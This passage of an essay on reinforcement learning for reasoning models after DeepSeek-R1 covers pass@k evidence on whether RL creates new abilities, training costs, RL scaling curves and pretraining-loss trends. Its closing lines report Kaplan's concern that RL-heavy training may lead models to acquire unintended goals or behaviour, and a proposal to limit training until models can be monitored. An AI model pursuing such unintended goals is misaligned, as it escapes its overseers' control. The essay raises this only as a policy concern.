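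DeepSeek describes another way the algorithm affects response length. PPO usually subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token for drifting from the reference model. These penalties add up over a long response, which may keep responses short. GRPO keeps the penalty out of the reward, so responses have more room to grow.

### How much depends on the base model

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied RL to ten base models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose in all ten models, and responses grew longer in nine. The researchers used GPT-4o to identify behaviours such as checking a result or backtracking because they considered word counts too crude.

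Their results are some of the best evidence for DeepSeek's claim. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking rose from almost nothing to about 50%. Checking also increased three- to fourfold in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. But Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B reflected often from the start, and how often they did so hardly changed even though their responses got longer. Mistral-7B-v0.1 also wrote longer responses, but many were gibberish in mixed languages that ran on until they hit the length limit. Longer responses therefore don't reliably indicate self-correction.

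Leaked text from OpenAI's models cannot explain every success. DeepSeek ran one experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B because it was released in August 2024, a month before o1. With RL, the model beat Qwen's instruction-tuned version on both the 2024 AIME and the 2025 AIME, where it scored 18.1% against 4.6%. DeepSeek reports only scores for this model, so the experiment shows that its mathematics improved but not that self-correction emerged. However, Zeng and colleagues did measure more checking in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, which are also older than o1.

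RL still needs a suitable base model, as DeepSeek's failed early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters showed. Liu and colleagues found that RL raised the average score of Llama-3.2-3B on five mathematics benchmarks only from 3.3% to 6.8%. An existing version with extra pretraining on mathematical text rose from 6.0% to 14.8% with RL.

An unsuitable template can also make RL look more powerful than it is. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on the same benchmarks with the bare question, but only 7.9% with DeepSeek's template. RL raised the score to about 40% with either prompt, so much of the apparent gain with the template came from recovering an ability the template had suppressed. This matters mainly for the many attempts to reproduce R1-Zero with Qwen models, because DeepSeek-V3-Base seldom answers a bare question and does better with the template.

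### New ability or better odds?

If a base model can already reflect, RL may only make it solve reliably what it used to solve occasionally. Researchers test this by comparing pass@k before and after RL. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A base model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. If RL raises the chance per attempt to 60%, pass@1 improves thirtyfold while pass@256 hardly changes. An RL model that still beats the base model on pass@$k$ at large $k$ may have gained a new ability, but if its lead disappears, RL has probably just made each attempt more likely to succeed.

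Yang Yue and colleagues made this comparison in 2025. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), they found that RL often raised pass@1 but failed to raise pass@k at large $k$, and sometimes lowered it. Yue's team concluded that RL mainly helps a model find solutions the base model could already reach. Pass@k can fall at large $k$ because RL makes responses less varied, so some rare solutions may disappear. Zeng and colleagues found the opposite with Mistral-Small-24B, whose RL version stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of the base model on competition problems for $k$ up to 128.

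Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. The pretraining problems needed two to ten arithmetic operations. On new problems in this range, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 when it used training problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally. The gains disappeared when the training problems were much too easy or too hard.

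On this account, Yue's team saw no new ability because it tested models on standard mathematics and programming, which pretraining already covers well. The experiment shows that RL can extend what a model can do, but its models were too small to show how often this happens in large ones.

In a more ordinary setting, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang et al., 2026) found that RL only made correct answers more likely. The study collected 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model's pass@k on these problems was 23.5% with one attempt, 60% with four and 100% with 64, so it could already solve every problem that RL had seemingly fixed. These are grade-school problems, though, and harder ones might give a different result.

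In another experiment with an instruction-tuned model of the same size, Du and colleagues found that most of the early improvement came from putting answers in the required format. A further 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when the grader ignored format. They consider this a modest but real gain in reasoning.

### The few decisions that RL changes

A small number of token choices can produce most of RL's gain in accuracy and most of the extra length. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 AIME problems and ran its RL version on the same text. Wherever the two models disagreed on the most likely next token, the researchers used the RL version's choice. This affected about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL version's 19.3%. It also nearly doubled the length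 of the responses, to about the length of the RL version's.

Few of those decisions involve words like "wait". In 38 successful solutions to problems the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about three-quarters of the substitutions were ordinary changes of wording, while opening and pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait" made up about 2%. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL version usually does, recovered 35% of the gain. But when a fixed rule inserted "Wait" after certain formulas, accuracy fell to 4.5%. The RL version itself writes "Wait" nearly six times per response, so the word seems to help only in the right places. R1-Zero's sharp rise in "wait" is therefore poor evidence of better self-correction unless the word appears where there is something to correct.

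The team also drew up to 512 samples per problem to compare the models at large $k$:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| RL version | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base model with the RL version's choices at disagreements | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The RL version loses its whole lead over the base model by 256 attempts, as in the work of Yue's team. The combination of the two models does better than the RL version, perhaps because it keeps more of the base model's variety. The combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance, and it runs both models at every token, so the result does not show that RL alone created new solutions.

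Cai and colleagues did raise pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, but not with RL alone. Before each round of RL, they fine-tuned the model on a few of a teacher's worked solutions to problems at or just beyond the model's limit. Ordinary RL without this fine-tuning lowered pass@256 by half a point on average.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that RL alone can create new abilities by raising the success rate of each step. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem $0.3^5 \approx 0.24\%$ of the time. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it solves the problem 16.8% of the time. They trained models only on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. They report that RL made previously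 unsolvable chains solvable, and that the success rate on a chain closely tracked the product of the success rates of its steps.

Whether this counts as a new ability depends on what "unsolvable" means. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if 128 attempts all fail, but no number of failures can prove that a base model is unable to solve it. Failing 128 times only suggests a success rate below about 2.3%. A model with a 0.24% chance per attempt would fail all 128 attempts 73% of the time.

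Lucky guesses also matter more at large $k$. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. High pass@k scores may therefore overstate what a base model can work out. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this problem by requiring every step to be correct as well as the answer. They could check both automatically because they had generated the problems themselves.

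## How DeepSeek-R1 changed views of scaling

Before 2024, scaling a language model mostly meant pretraining a larger model on more text. Researchers tracked the benefit through the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as the amount of training computation $C$ grows, roughly in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$. Ten times as much computation therefore lowers the loss by about 11%. The improvement is small but predictable, so a company could estimate how much a larger model would lower the loss before paying to train it.

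By the end of 2024, some observers thought progress from scaling up pretraining was coming to an end. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), a working draft dated 27 January 2025, described growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to reasoning instead. Caputo was concerned that lawmakers in the United States, Europe and China had largely assumed that more advanced AI would come from more pretraining.

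### What o1 and R1 added

OpenAI's o1 gave companies something else to scale. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), includes two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME. Accuracy rises in one as OpenAI uses more computation for RL, and in the other as the trained model uses more computation on each problem (test-time compute). Both graphs use a logarithmic scale for computation, so each further step in accuracy requires multiplying the computation, much as in pretraining. *o1 a technical primer* describes the older scaling laws as exchanging training compute for better predictions, and the new ones as exchanging test-time compute for better decisions.

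A model can use test-time compute by writing a longer chain of thought or by making more attempts. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt each, 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. GPT-4o improved only from 9.3% with one attempt to 13.4% with a vote over 64, so an ordinary chat model could not match o1 just by voting over more answers.

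Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek made a similar comparison for R1 on competition mathematics problems from 2024. They report that R1 solved 61.8% with about 8,800 thinking tokens per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. The models differ in more than the length of their answers, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from the extra tokens. Long chains of thought also add a recurring cost, since a company pays for them each time someone asks a question, in addition to the one-time cost of RL training.

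R1 scored about as well as o1, but DeepSeek also published its training method and released the model's weights (its trained parameters), so other groups could run R1, study it and build on it. OpenAI had not described o1's RL algorithm, and it hid the model's raw chains of thought, partly for competitive reasons.

### The market reaction and the two training costs

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The following week its app reached the top of Apple's App Store, and NBC DFW reported that this "roiled U.S. markets". Shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell by about 17%. Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, called the fall "baffling" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he published that same week.

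One popular claim was that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what had cost American companies billions. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it released in December 2024. DeepSeek estimated that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per hour for each chip. Turning V3's base model into R1-Zero and R1 cost another $294,000, which DeepSeek disclosed only with the Nature paper the following September. This added about 5% to the cost of V3, for a total of about $5.9 million.

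Both figures leave out salaries, the price of the chips, and the experiments that led to the final runs. The R1 figure also leaves out the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on. Amodei cites reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. If so, its total spending was not vastly different from that of American AI companies.

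The comparison with "billions" also compared the cost of one training run with the budgets of whole companies. Amodei says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. V3 was therefore several times cheaper to train, and Amodei says it was also a weaker model.

### Did computing power matter less?

Some people read R1 as showing that clever engineering could replace large computing budgets. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that Chinese engineers were learning to use limited computing power more efficiently, and that US chip restrictions might be speeding up China's progress. On this view, the fall in Nvidia's shares made some sense, because a company that can train a good model with fewer chips might buy fewer.

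Amodei disagreed. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold each year, so a model as good as the leading American ones from a year earlier should cost about a quarter as much. He judged V3 worse than those models by a factor of about two in computation, so even an eightfold saving would have fit the trend. He also thought that savings make companies spend more. If a new technique halves the cost of a given result, a company will usually keep its budget and train a better model, because better models are worth so much.

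He explained R1 by saying that RL on chains of thought was new and companies had spent very little on it. At that stage, he wrote, spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough to get huge gains, so several companies could build a good reasoning model if they already had a strong pretrained one. He called this a temporary "crossover point" and expected it to pass as companies raised their RL spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

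Amodei ran a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend export controls, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. But the $294,000 cost that DeepSeek later reported supports his guess that producing R1 from V3 "was probably very cheap".

Some evidence also suggests that companies which publish their weights found it harder to keep up. In November 2026, Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that the best open-weight reasoning models had been gaining 13.3 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, put the gain for the best models of any kind at 16.6 points a year. These rates suggest a slowly widening gap, though they don't show that RL spending caused it.

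The prediction of ever larger training budgets is harder to square with the evidence. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations each to train, and often far less. A common rule of thumb puts pretraining at six operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

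$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}.$$

McCandlish's upper limit is about 30 times that. A run of that size would cost roughly $170 million at V3's cost per operation, while Amodei had expected companies to train multi-billion-dollar models. Efficiency seems to have mattered more for individual runs than he expected. Companies may still have needed many chips, because they also use them for experiments and for answering users' questions, and long chains of thought make answering more expensive.

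### How far RL can scale

Another response to Amodei's new curve is that progress along it may soon become too expensive. The philosopher Toby Ord argued this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in 2025. He compared how much information a model receives in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so specifying one takes about 16 bits. Each token of pretraining text can therefore give the model up to 16 bits of information, or about 11 if the model has already learned how common each token is.

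In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, the model has to write a whole answer before it learns anything. If it has a chance $p$ of being right, the result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is at most 1 bit, when $p$ is 50%, and only 0.08 bits when $p$ is 1%. With 8,800 tokens per answer, as in R1's competition test, pretraining on the same number of tokens could supply almost 100,000 bits at 11 bits per token. The ratio gets worse as tasks grow longer.

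The calculation is right, but some bits are more useful than others. Much of the information from pretraining is incidental, such as which of two synonyms an author chose, whereas the reward concerns exactly what the training is meant to improve. R1-Zero's large gain on AIME cost less than $300,000, which would be hard to explain if only information per token mattered. I expect Ord's argument to matter more later, when the easy gains are gone and a single attempt may take hours.

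Budgets set a simpler limit. When RL costs 5% as much as pretraining, a company can increase RL spending tenfold and raise its total training bill by less than half. Once the two cost about the same, RL spending can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

Dhillon, Brandfonbrener, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured what the extra computation buys. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since its first release, writes as

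$$r_C = r_0 + (A - r_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the score before RL, $C$ is the computation used for RL, and $A$ is the ceiling that the score approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed to reach half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the score rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with $B = 1$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ at 10,000 GPU-hours. These are invented numbers, but they show the shape:

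| GPU-hours of RL | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 23.6% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% |

The first two tenfold increases each add 16.4 points, and the third adds 3.2. Someone who saw only the first three rows might expect the gains to continue.

The curve is useful because researchers can fit it to the early part of a run and predict the rest. Dhillon and colleagues did this with their own training method, ScaleRL, on a model with 8 billion parameters. They ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours, and the result closely followed the prediction. That is a lot of RL for a small model: at $2 an hour, DeepSeek's $294,000 would pay for 147,000 GPU-hours, on a model more than 80 times larger. (The chips may not be comparable.)

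So RL on a given model levels off, but the ceiling can move. According to the survey, longer answers and larger batches raise it, though progress is slower at first. Model size mattered most. A larger model with 16 expert sub-networks, which uses 17 billion parameters per token, matched and then passed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL computation. DeepSeek's failed attempts with small base models also suggest that size matters. If RL mainly makes a model's existing solutions more reliable, as one side of the pass@k dispute holds, that would help explain why the ceiling depends on the base model, since a better one would have more solutions to draw on. Whether or not that view is right, RL does not remove the need for better pretraining.

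### Had pretraining run out?

OpenAI published the best evidence on this question in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) discloses the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured before any RL. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict large amounts of data.

OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) reports 0.732 for an unreleased model. A model with loss $L$ gives the correct next token a (geometric) average probability of $e^{-L}$, so these losses correspond to about 37%, 40% and 48%.

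Most of the improvement in loss came at the end. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The talk of a wall therefore described a real slow period at OpenAI, but that period ended. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception.

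A slow period need not mean that pretraining had stopped working. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw treats this as the leading hypothesis but does not claim to have shown it. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research.

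The measurements have weaknesses. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss, and OpenAI concedes that the sample is small. Ord also objects that newer models train on more code, so a test on code may make them look better than they are. That last worry is less serious because Ivanov found, across 19 open-weight models, that the main result hardly changed when he measured the loss on web text instead. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wants the same graph with computation on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

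None of this improvement in loss is a direct effect of RL. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage. That makes it possible to compare models that are about equally good at prediction but had different training afterwards. Kaplan does so using Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. These are his figures for OpenAI's models, as reported by 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

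| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. GPT-4.5, a product of better pretraining in the same period, was clearly better at prediction than both models but scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o and 12 points lower than o3. Anthropic's models followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

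Timing alone is weaker evidence for RL. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, and says this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and the growing focus on RL. But OpenAI did not announce o1 until September, so something else may have contributed.

Ivanov gives the broadest estimate of how much progress happens outside pretraining, based on 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equally good base models, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52% of the overall rate for open-weight models, with a range of 35 to 75%. The estimate covers everything after pretraining, including RL, distillation and longer chains of thought. Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models.

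The division matters for policy because Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree not to cross limits based partly on pretraining loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If Ivanov's estimate holds more widely, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Kaplan also expects the limit to push companies to put more effort into RL, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of models acquiring unintended goals or behaviour.
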